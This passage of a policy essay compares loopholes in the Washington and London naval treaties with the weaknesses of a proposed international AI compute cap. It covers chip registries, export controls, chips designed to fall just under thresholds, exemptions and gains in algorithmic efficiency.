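An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling. The table assumes that all the missing chips are in one place with fast connections between them.

| Share missing | Chips | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Possible runs of that size in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 140 MW | 2.8 hours | about 3,150 |
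| 0.1% | 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | about 315 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 11.6 days | about 31 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 140 kW | 116 days | 3 |

If the chips achieved only half the assumed speed, each run would take twice as long, but that would hardly change the conclusion. Even 32 chips, about three in every million, could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. If the 450,000 chips in the smuggling estimate each matched an H100, together they could reach it in 37 minutes.

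A small gap in naval accounts was much less serious than a small gap in chip accounts would be. One per cent of the American battleship allowance was 5,250 tons, too little to build a battleship. Hidden chips are useful in much smaller quantities because the cap applies to each training run, and the same chips can be used for one run after another or for a single, much longer run.

A registry is unlikely to be accurate to three chips in a million, so it probably could not rule out every run above 10^24 FLOP, but it might rule out much larger ones. At the same speed, 10,000 hidden chips would need 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is enough, on Kaplan's figures, to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models. With 1,000 chips, it would take more than three years. A registry that accounted for all but 0.01 per cent of chips would make it hard to train a model on that scale in secret, though dozens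 of smaller violations a year would still be possible.

Power use and satellite images have a similar limit. A site that draws 140 megawatts uses as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes. It needs a substation and large cooling equipment, which analysts can see from above and compare with the list of declared sites. A site that draws 140 kilowatts uses about as much as 115 homes and could be in an ordinary commercial building. Even a large site might look like a data centre for other work, or analysts might mistake its chips for older ones. Baker and colleagues describe satellite images and public information as less robust supplements to their six layers of checks.

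### American rules on tracking

The United States is closer than any other country to requiring companies to track AI chips after sale, but it aims to keep the chips from China and other adversaries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on chips for overseas data centres (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule adds restrictions on sales to data centres in more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. It also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will divert chips elsewhere. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to obtain the licences.

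The rule makes data centres, chip factories and exporters investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. This addresses the remote users whom location checks miss. The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies based in the embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips. The department issued it as an "interim final" rule, without the usual notice and public comment.

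The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring a way to verify where exported chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose among several methods, including facility inspections, company statements and measurements of signal delay. If it accepted only company statements, it would have no better evidence than the navies had from one another's declared tonnages.

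Opponents have described the bill as a step towards letting the government disable chips remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is campaigning for it, quotes a clause that bars interpreting the bill as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that Congress is passing it as part of the annual defence bill, which limits debate on a new kind of control.

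On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval the three bills needed to be included. One of the other two would ban sales to China of chips in Nvidia's Blackwell class, which is newer than the H100, for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, but they had not done so by 5 December.

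Nvidia has meanwhile started to track some chips itself. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. However, CSET found that inventory software was not secure enough against a determined smuggler.

### A registry that rivals could trust

A treaty registry between the United States and China could use equipment similar to these tracking systems, but a treaty requires different information from export control. In its 2025 report, CNAS recommended location software so that a chip's owner could prove that the chip was not in China. Signal delay works well for this, because a quick reply to a server in Germany, for example, rules China out. Senator Elizabeth Warren described the aim of tagging an exported chip: "so we can tell what country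 it goes to".

If China joined a treaty, millions of chips would be there legally, and inspectors would need to know whether each one was in a declared data centre or in a building an hour's drive away. One extra millisecond of delay could mean another 100 km of fibre, and ordinary network delays vary by more than a millisecond. The two sides could reduce the error by placing a trusted server inside each declared site, but inspectors with that much access could also read the chips' serial numbers.

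A registry would also have to include chips that American export rules don't cover. The United States would have to declare the chips it keeps at home, and China would have to declare the ones it makes. Tang and Tran see no sign that American sales of H200 chips, which are more capable than H100s, are slowing China's drive to replace foreign technology. A registry of Nvidia's exports would miss both the chips kept in the United States and those made in China, including any that a Chinese factory made for the state in secret.

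Who runs the system also matters. An American company writes the software on Nvidia's chips, and the US government would use the results against Chinese buyers. China would have little reason to accept those results as proof of American compliance, or to let the same system report on its military sites. The United States would have the same doubts about readings from Huawei's chips. China denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains when Congress moved to put them into the defence bill in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It would probably see a registry that grew out of those bills the same way.

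Scher and colleagues try to avoid this by supporting independent checks by the United States and China. Each would use its own intelligence as well as the coalition's findings, so neither would have to accept the other's word for how many chips existed. But each would have to let the other's inspectors into places it now keeps closed, and the inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared sites. If they could visit only declared data centres, a rumour about any other building would be as hard to settle as the rumours about Japan's islands.

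## Exemptions and designs built to the limit

Registries and inspections can expose a party that breaks a rule, but they don't help against one that obeys it and still gains most of what the rule was meant to prevent. The naval powers did this fairly openly in the 1920s by designing ships to suit the treaty's wording. Most of these ships would have passed any inspection, and only a better-drafted treaty could have prevented them.

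### Cruisers at the ceiling

Naval Gazing (2018) reports that the delegates eventually dropped the idea of a total limit on cruisers from the 1922 treaty because they disagreed over how many Britain should have. Britain believed it needed 70 to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted it to have. The delegates based the limit for each ship, 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, on the British *Hawkins* class, which were among the largest cruisers of the day.

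Most cruisers were much smaller. The American *Omaha* class, then under construction, displaced about 7,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. A ship built to the treaty limit could outfight one of these, so the large navies all began building to the limit. U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) credits the conference with "creating the 10,000-ton cruiser carrying 8-inch guns". Earl Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, complained in 1927 that the limit had made nearly every British cruiser obsolete at once and enforced a standard of 10,000 tons for all future ones (*New Cruisers*, a New Zealand newspaper item on Papers Past).

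The first American cruisers of the new type, *Pensacola* and *Salt Lake City*, carried ten 8-inch guns each. Their designers saved weight so carefully that the ships came out at about 9,100 tons, and the designers of later classes used the spare tonnage for armour.

The London treaty of 1930 put cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches in a separate category, and navies built to that boundary too. Japan gave the *Mogami* class fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and the United States replied with the *Brooklyn* class, which carried fifteen 6-inch guns and displaced slightly less than 10,000 tons.

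A compute cap could also lead developers who would otherwise stay well below it to train up to the limit. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP might go to just under 10^24 if its competitors did. The cruiser limit pulled sizes up because it was higher than the tonnage of almost every cruiser afloat. But the cap that Scher and colleagues propose is lower than the training compute of the leading models, so it would hold the largest developers back even if it drew smaller ones up.

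Every run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval, so inspectors would also notice if developers sized many runs just under the cap. They would miss the same pattern just under 10^22 FLOP, because developers would not have to report those runs. MIRI acknowledges it is betting that 10^22 FLOP will be too little to train a superintelligence, even if someone secretly develops better algorithms despite the restrictions on research.

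### *Ryujo* and the 10,000-ton floor

The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a warship "in excess of 10,000 tons" designed specifically and exclusively to carry aircraft. The tonnage of a carrier of 10,000 tons or less therefore did not count towards the national total.

Japan's carrier allowance was 81,000 tons, and its two large conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, had a combined declared tonnage of 53,800. This gap in the definition meant Japan could build a small carrier without using any of the remaining 27,200 tons. The navy planned *Ryujo* at about 7,900 tons and laid the keel on 26 November 1929.

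Less than five months later, the London conference ended the exemption, so *Ryujo* would count towards Japan's total. Article 3 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* replaced the old definition with one that covered any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement".

*Ryujo* was also a poor ship. During construction, the navy doubled its required aircraft capacity to 48 and added a second hangar on top of the first, which made the narrow, lightly built ship top-heavy. After the torpedo boat *Tomozuru* capsized in 1934, the navy gave *Ryujo* ballast and bulges, and after a typhoon in 1935 it raised the bow. By 1936 the ship displaced about 10,400 tons, so it would have been a carrier even under the definition it was meant to escape. Japan completed no others of the type.

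The negotiators had come to London mainly to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and they were lucky with the timing. If the conference had met three years later, Japan could have had several small carriers in service and a strong reason to defend the old definition.

Article 8 of the same treaty also created a new exemption for surface warships of 600 tons or less, whatever their weapons. Japan designed a class of torpedo boats, including *Tomozuru*, to fit under this limit and gave them roughly half the armament of a destroyer, which was too much for so small a hull.

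In the Scher draft, the equivalent of the 10,000-ton floor is the limit of sixteen H100s, below which a group of chips can stay outside monitored sites. The draft treats chips as one group if they are in the same place, if the connections between them can carry more than 25 gigabits a second (faster than an ordinary internet connection), or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". A definition based only on location would let an owner divide a large group among several buildings and connect them. The draft also forbids owners to split up a group or rotate chips among sites to escape monitoring.

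Splitting training across several runs is harder to deal with. The draft applies its limits to each training run and leaves unclear whether successive runs on the same model count together. Inspectors could refuse a second large run on a model, but they would not hear about runs below 10^22 FLOP. The treaty could instead count all of a model's earlier training toward the limits. Developers would then have to keep a training history for every model they built on, including downloaded models.

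### *Lexington* and *Saratoga*

In 1921 the United States was building six battlecruisers of the *Lexington* class. The Washington treaty would have required it to scrap all six, but Article IX, "in order to effect economy", let it convert two of them into 33,000-ton aircraft carriers.

The US Navy had already drawn up plans for large carriers, and it chose to convert the two hulls closest to completion. *Washington Cherry Trees I./ Part 3* (2017), a hobbyist's history of the class, puts the cost of each conversion at $22 million, compared with $27 million for a new carrier. The conversion figure excludes nearly $7 million that the navy had already spent on each hull. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* entered service in 1927 with eight 8-inch guns each, the most the treaty allowed on a carrier of their size.

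The clause saved money, but it also turned two ships that would otherwise have been scrapped under the treaty into some of the most useful in the fleet. The navy used them in annual exercises to work out how to attack with aircraft carriers. Somogyi and Blanton point out that the powers had already used most of their battleship allowance but little of their carrier allowance. They think the treaty's carrier clauses did much to encourage carrier construction and the later dominance of carriers in naval warfare.

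The two-ship limit restricted conversions, and both ships also counted towards the total American carrier tonnage. According to a history of American carriers on the Federation of American Scientists website, the two ships used 66,000 of the 135,000 tons allowed, leaving 69,000 for other carriers.

Existing AI models pose a problem for a compute cap similar to the one unfinished hulls posed for the naval treaties. A developer that could not train a new model above 10^24 FLOP could instead improve an existing model that already exceeded that limit. Scher and colleagues therefore treat any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, with a limit of 10^23 FLOP. They argue that a treaty could stop large modifications of these models even though it could not stop people from using them.

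The limit of 10^23 FLOP is about 3 per cent of the compute originally used to train DeepSeek-V3. That is still ample for ordinary adjustments. DeepSeek's own post-training of the model took 5,000 chip-hours, or about 6 × 10^21 FLOP at the rate of its pretraining, which is a sixteenth of the limit. But the limit would probably have stopped DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the company made by training DeepSeek-V3 further. Scher and colleagues estimate R1's total training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The figures are rounded, but the difference between the two models suggests that the extra training used several times the limit.

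Unlike the Washington treaty, the draft doesn't limit the number of conversions. With approval, anyone could further train any existing model above the cap. The 10^23 FLOP limit on this training also becomes less strict as post-training methods improve, because the same compute would add more capability each year.

### The 3,000-ton refit allowance

The American designers soon found that 33,000 tons was not enough. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* would each displace nearly 36,000 tons. Removing half the machinery would have solved the problem but made the ships about seven knots slower, which the navy would not accept.

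The justification for the extra weight was a clause on modernising old ships. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, generally forbade navies to rebuild the capital ships and carriers they kept. But they could "equip existing tonnage" with bulges to protect against torpedoes or decks to protect against bombs, adding up to 3,000 tons per ship. The clause was apparently meant for ships in mid-career, because aircraft and submarines had become more dangerous since those ships were designed.

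The Americans applied the exemption to carriers that were not yet finished. On their reading, up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack did not count towards the 33,000-ton limit, so each carrier could displace 36,000 tons. The Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* shows a plan the designers sent to the secretary of the navy in April 1922, two and a half months after the treaty was signed. The plan lists a normal displacement of 38,830 tons, which included some fuel, and 33,000 tons under "a special treaty definition".

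This reading was doubtful. The clause covered ships that a country retained, and the treaty required these two to be scrapped unless they were converted into carriers. Article IX also gave 33,000 tons as the maximum without mentioning any allowance. But no other power formally challenged the reading, so it stood. The excess was about 9 per cent, nearly as large as that of Japan's *Myoko*-class cruisers. Unlike Japan, the United States could point to a clause, but a foreign officer who relied on the counted tonnage would have been just as wrong about the ship's size.

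The purpose of the allowance did little to restrict its use. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* would have had torpedo protection anyway. The navy could keep the full set of engines by leaving the weight of that protection out of the count.

Carve-outs for approved uses would have the same weakness. The Scher draft lets its technical body authorise them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. Some of these runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP. A large model approved for medical use might also be good at chemistry or programming, and further training could strengthen those abilities. The naval allowance was capped at 3,000 tons, but the draft sets no maximum for a carve-out.

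The draft also improves on the 1922 naval rule, which left each government to interpret the allowance for itself. Under the draft, the technical body would decide, and the United States or China could veto its decision.

Exceptions were common by 1930, as Michael Krepon notes in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), but the London treaty had a stricter way to limit them. It listed certain minelayers, tenders and other "special vessels" by name and left them out of the totals. A new ship built for the same purpose generally had to count toward the totals unless it was small, slow and lightly armed, so most of the exemptions would lapse when the listed ships left service. A compute treaty could likewise exempt one named training run, with its own limit and a description of the data, instead of exempting all medical runs. Each hospital or car company would then have to apply separately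 and wait for an answer.

### Nvidia's chips for China

American export controls on AI chips provide the closest modern case of a company designing products around a published limit. The Commerce Department rates a chip's arithmetic by multiplying its speed by the bits per operation, as Scher and colleagues also do. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its rating is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

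On 7 October 2022 the department required a licence to sell China any chip that both had a rating of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. About a month later Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It did the same to the H100 in 2023 and called the result the H800.

| Chip | Arithmetic rating | Connection to other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Treatment of sales to China |
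|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence required since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 | Licence required since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4.8 | Eligible for licences case by case since January 2026 |

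The slower connection mattered less than the regulators had hoped. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art, on H800s, which were built to satisfy the rule. The company's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, and arranged the work so that most data moved while the rest of the chip was calculating.

The department closed the gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping the connection test, so a chip could now need a licence because of its arithmetic rating alone. For less powerful chips, it added a second measure, the rating divided by the chip's area, and a middle tier in which the seller had to notify the government before exporting. This tier covered many chips rated between 2,400 and 4,800.

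Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a rating of 2,368, just over 1 per cent below the bottom of that range. It kept the full-speed connection but had only 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, which made it weak for training. It was much better at running finished models, because its memory was faster than the H100's and producing text one word at a time often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic.

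In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a product to get just under the line, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government took sixteen months, until April 2025, to tell Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence, citing the chip's memory and connection speeds. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the order arrived.

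Since then the policy has loosened. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license the H20 again, and in December it decided to allow sales of the far more powerful H200. A rule of January 2026 made chips eligible for case-by-case licences if their rating was below 21,000 and their memory speed below 6.5 terabytes a second. It also limited a seller's shipments of each product to China to half the quantity shipped to American customers. The rule combined a limit on each chip with a limit on quantity, as the London treaty had done for cruisers. In early December 2026 Congress was preparing to tighten the policy for the next generation of chips through the defence bill's proposed ban on sales of Blackwell-class chips to China.

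The parallel has limits. Nvidia was a seller looking for revenue, while a government under a compute cap would be seeking capability for itself. The Commerce Department could also change its rules without asking another country, and still took about a year to deal with the A800. On the other hand, a chip company can adjust a product precisely by switching off parts of it, whereas the designers of *Pensacola* missed their target by 900 tons. Training runs are also easy to adjust, because a developer can stop one just before it reaches the limit.

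### What better drafting would cost

The London treaty dealt with the treaty cruiser by limiting each navy's total tonnage in that class. A compute treaty could similarly limit how much approved training a country did in a year. An annual total of 10^26 FLOP, for example, would allow 100 runs at the cap. Countries would then have less reason to bring every run up to the cap, since larger runs would use up more of the allowance. But negotiators would have to agree on national shares, which the Scher draft avoids. Each government would also have to ration training among its own companies, universities and hospitals, and a hospital could lose its run because a software company had used up that year's allowance.

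A definition based on function is harder to design around than one based on size. The 1930 definition of a carrier worked because a flight deck is easy to recognise. But it depended on what a ship was "designed" for, and in the mid-1930s Japan laid down two submarine tenders that it could later finish as carriers.

Chips are harder to classify by function than ships, because the same chip can train a model, run one or simulate the weather. Scher and colleagues' proposal therefore covers any large enough group of chips that someone could configure for AI. A physics laboratory or film studio with more than sixteen H100s would have to accept monitoring even if it had never trained a model.

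Testing more than one characteristic also helps. The draft counts a group of chips as large if either its arithmetic speed or its memory exceeds that of sixteen H100s. With the speed test alone, an owner could keep 106 H20s outside monitored sites, because each H20 has a low rated speed. The memory test reduces that number to 13, because an H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and sixteen H100s have 1,280. However, the rule then also covers people who need a lot of memory for harmless work.

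Graduated thresholds reduce the reward for stopping just below a line, because the duties increase in steps. The H20 shows that a company may still design for the lowest step. For the steps to be useful, the lowest must be low enough to cover many harmless projects. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^22 would cost about $10,000. Most hobbyists wouldn't spend that much, but a university group could easily spend it on one experiment, which would then need American and Chinese approval under the draft.

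Finally, someone has to be able to change the rules when a gap appears. The Washington treaty provided for a conference on technical developments, but only after eight years in force. Governments could sometimes act faster by agreeing on how to interpret a treaty. In 1930 several American admirals thought the London treaty would let a navy replace an old light cruiser with a heavy one, and the United States, Britain and Japan exchanged notes ruling this out.

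The Scher draft would allow even faster changes. If delay would create a security risk, the director-general could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted size of a group of chips or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. This power would make the rules less predictable for ordinary users, since a laboratory could buy chips for a lawful project and find the project forbidden a week later. Because the council acts by consensus, a country that benefited from a gap could also reopen it after thirty days by blocking approval.

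Even thirty days is long compared with some training runs. Ten thousand H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day, so the first developer might finish before an amendment was made. When the powers changed the definition of a carrier, *Ryujo* counted against Japan's allowance, which left less for other ships. A model trained before an amendment would not count against any allowance, and its owner could keep using it.

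## Gaining strength that the limit does not count

Even a treaty without loopholes would have left navies free to improve whatever it didn't measure. They spent money on types of ship with no total limit, and their engineers fitted more fighting power into each ton. Both are forms of qualitative substitution, gaining strength through features, types of weapon or methods that a limit does not count. Inspectors could not have stopped this substitution, because most of it was legal. Substitution is a bigger problem for a compute cap than it was for the naval treaties, because AI developers are learning to get more from each operation much faster than shipbuilders learned to get more from each ton.

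### From battleships to cruisers and submarines

General naval reference works give these numbers of ships that the five powers laid down, or converted from other types, between the signing of the Washington treaty and the end of 1936.

| Ships laid down or converted | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Cruisers with guns of about 8 inches | 18 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
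| Aircraft carriers | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

France, which had a small battleship allowance, built 31 large *Redoutable*-class submarines. Michael Krepon argues in Arms Control Wonk that the treaty merely redirected competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, and calls the ten-year break in battleship building "a fiction".

Navies replaced only part of what they gave up. By Krepon's own figures, the United States, Britain and Japan gave up 1,777,000 tons of capital ships between them, some old and some unfinished. Their 45 heavy cruisers came to about 435,000 declared tons, a quarter as much. Tight budgets also limited how far navies could switch to other ships. In 1925 the head of the US Navy, Admiral Edward Eberle, wanted modernised battleships, longer-range submarines, more carrier aircraft and new 10,000-ton cruisers. President Calvin Coolidge told the navy to choose, and Congress authorised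 eight of the cruisers but paid for only two, according to the historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute. He adds that historians now generally agree the treaties reduced defence spending, which they could not have done if navies had replaced everything they gave up.

### More fighting power from each ton

Treaty tonnage included the engines, so a navy that made them lighter could use the saved weight for guns or armour. Engineers raised the temperature and pressure of the steam, which let smaller boilers and turbines produce the same power. The machinery of the battlecruiser *Hood*, completed in 1920, weighed more than 5,000 tons and produced 144,000 horsepower. Fifteen years later, the Japanese cruiser *Mogami* produced 152,000 horsepower, though the whole ship weighed little more than a quarter as much as *Hood*.

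Welding saved weight in the hull because welders could join steel plates edge to edge, whereas shipyards had traditionally overlapped the plates and riveted them together. Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles still limited to 10,000-ton ships, used welding and diesel engines in *Deutschland*, a ship with six 11-inch guns, but the ship exceeded the limit anyway.

Other improvements added almost no weight. Better fire control equipment, which calculates where to aim by allowing for the movement of both ships while the shell is in the air, produced more hits from the same guns. Several navies also altered old battleships so that their guns could point higher and shoot further.

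Japan's oxygen torpedo, which entered service in the 1930s, was probably the largest uncounted gain. It burned its fuel in almost pure oxygen instead of compressed air, which is nearly four-fifths nitrogen, a gas that does not help fuel burn. It could travel about 20 kilometres at 48 knots, roughly four times as far as the main American destroyer torpedo at a similar speed. It also left little wake, because most of its exhaust dissolved in the water. Even the 1936 treaty, which required detailed reports on ships, covered their torpedo tubes but not the range of their torpedoes. In November 1942, eight Japanese destroyers met an American force off Guadalcanal and torpedoed four heavy cruisers, one of which sank.

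### The *Tomozuru* disaster

Japan also put more weapons on some ships than the hulls could safely carry. The torpedo boat *Tomozuru*, designed to fit under the London treaty's 600-ton exemption, had three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes. A ship rolls back upright only if its weight is low enough in the hull, and guns, tubes and a tall bridge add weight high up. On 12 March 1934, within weeks of entering service, *Tomozuru* capsized in a storm near the naval base at Sasebo. About 100 of its 113 crew died.

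The navy relieved its chief designer, Kikuo Fujimoto, and checked the stability of its other ships. It gave *Tomozuru* and its sisters lighter guns, half as many torpedo tubes, a lower bridge and ballast. The *Hatsuharu*-class destroyers, designed to displace 1,400 tons, had a similar fault. Rebuilding raised their displacement above 1,700 tons, removed three of their nine torpedo tubes and slowed them by about three knots. In September 1935 a typhoon tore the bows off two larger destroyers, and the navy had to strengthen hulls across the fleet.

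So part of the fighting power Japan had gained per ton was never usable. Foreign navies that compared the published figures would have overestimated these ships until 1934, as Japan's own admirals did.

### Whether the treaties hastened the aircraft carrier

A common claim is that by restricting battleships, the treaties pushed navies to develop the aircraft carrier, which replaced them. Some evidence supports this. The Washington treaty let the US Navy convert *Lexington* and *Saratoga* into carriers and stopped it from spending money on new battleships. The ban on new Pacific fortifications also meant the fleet needed ways to fight far from its bases. Dingman, citing the historian John Kuehn, argues that treaty and budget limits together made American admirals more innovative.

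But navies would have built carriers anyway. Britain had one with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and Japan laid down *Hosho* in 1920. The treaty also capped carriers, but for years the cap was not what limited their construction. After the two conversions, the United States still had about half its carrier allowance left, yet it laid down no more carriers until 1931, and Britain laid down no new ones until 1935. Navies did not abandon the battleship either, and the United States, Britain and Japan all laid down new ones in 1937.

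The other two large navies also reacted differently to the treaty. In Dingman's account, it reinforced the conservatism of British admirals, while Japanese admirals became preoccupied with ratios and spent too much on the huge *Yamato*-class battleships. The treaty probably brought forward the first big American carriers by a few years. It had much less effect on the engines and airframes that made carrier aircraft dangerous to battleships by 1941, and designers were improving those for many other reasons.

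### Effective compute

An AI developer under a compute cap can also get more from each counted unit. A standard way to measure this is effective compute:

E = C × g^t

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, and t is the number of years since a base date. If g is 3, a run needs a third as many operations as it did a year earlier to produce an equally capable model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the same idea as a shift in the curve that relates compute to capability, so that less compute achieves the same capability.

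Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated g at about 6. They used 1,324 test scores from 179 models to put all the models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

The number k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models in each family shared the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so:

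g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

On this estimate, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. Frontier capability actually rose by 0.55 units a year, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With fixed compute, developers would therefore take nearly two years to make an improvement of that size.

The estimate is very uncertain. Separate estimates for the three families were about 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the full range ran from 1 to 50. A second method, which followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, gave about 9. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6, and Scher and colleagues use 3. The table shows what three of these rates would mean for a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

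| Yearly gain (g) | Effective compute of a 10^24 run after two years | Cap needed after two years to hold E constant | Time until a 10^24 run matches a 10^26 run at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.6 years |
| 9 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.1 years |

At the central estimate, a developer under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP could, after two years, train a model that would have needed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. To keep effective compute constant, governments would have to cut the cap to a sixth of its previous level every year.

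These rates may be too low if models above the cap already exist, because developers can distil those models into smaller ones, and Ho and colleagues left out distilled models. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that algorithmic efficiency in reaching a level someone else has already reached improves by up to sixtyfold a year, although its discussion includes the view that this is an overestimate.

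### Would efficiency keep improving under a cap?

Ho and colleagues measured progress while the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. Nobody knows whether efficiency would improve as quickly if governments banned large runs.

Progress may slow under a cap, partly because developers find better methods through experiments, some of them large. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says such experiments are essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run. Some methods may also help only at large scale. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this, so they assumed that the yearly gain was the same at every scale. If the gain is smaller for small runs, the table exaggerates what developers could do under a cap. Investors would probably also fund less research if nobody could train a larger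 model.

A developer who may not train above 10^24 FLOP does not need to know what works at 10^26. A hundred experiments at 10^22 use the same amount of computing as one run at the cap, and the draft from Scher and colleagues does not limit how many experiments a developer can run. Chips once used for the largest runs would be free for small ones. Companies would also have a stronger motive to look for more efficient methods, as ship designers did, because efficiency would be one of the few ways left to get ahead. AI models that predate the cap could do some of the research.

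Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The company added that "in many cases they used considerably less", and the figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A commenter on that post points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

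机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, describes Kaplan's view that a company might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limits on its own research. A cap at that level might then hardly slow the company down.

But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use so much of it for experiments, generated data and reinforcement learning. The low training figures therefore suggest that a company with plenty of chips can make do with modest final runs, but they are poor evidence that efficiency would keep improving if experiments became scarce. A cap on each run would leave those chips free for experiments, so I expect it would slow progress in efficiency but not stop it.

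The rate may also be changing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Larger training runs could explain part of this acceleration, and Radar Digital notes that capability scores did not speed up as much.

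### Reinforcement learning, computing at use and better data

Developers can also shift operations from one stage of training to another. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on the company's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Epoch AI found that its own capability index rose 14 points a year once companies began training models to reason, compared with 6 points a year for other models. A compute cap can count reinforcement learning operations, but if they add more capability than pretraining does, a developer gains by moving part of its allowance to them.

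A training cap does not count the computing done when a model is used. A reasoning model writes out many steps before it answers, and its owner can improve its answers by letting it write more, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Like the oxygen torpedo, this adds strength without raising the figure that inspectors check. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so with 10^24 FLOP, the amount in one run at the cap, DeepSeek-V3 could generate about 13.5 trillion tokens, nearly as many as it was pretrained on. Its owner could repeat this whenever the chips were free.

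The estimate of g already includes some of this gain. Ho and colleagues used scores partly from models with long reasoning switched on, so some of the apparent improvement in training efficiency came from extra computing during the tests. The estimate also includes gains from better data, such as text that developers have filtered more carefully or generated for a particular skill. A rule that counts only operations treats training runs on poor and excellent data as equal.

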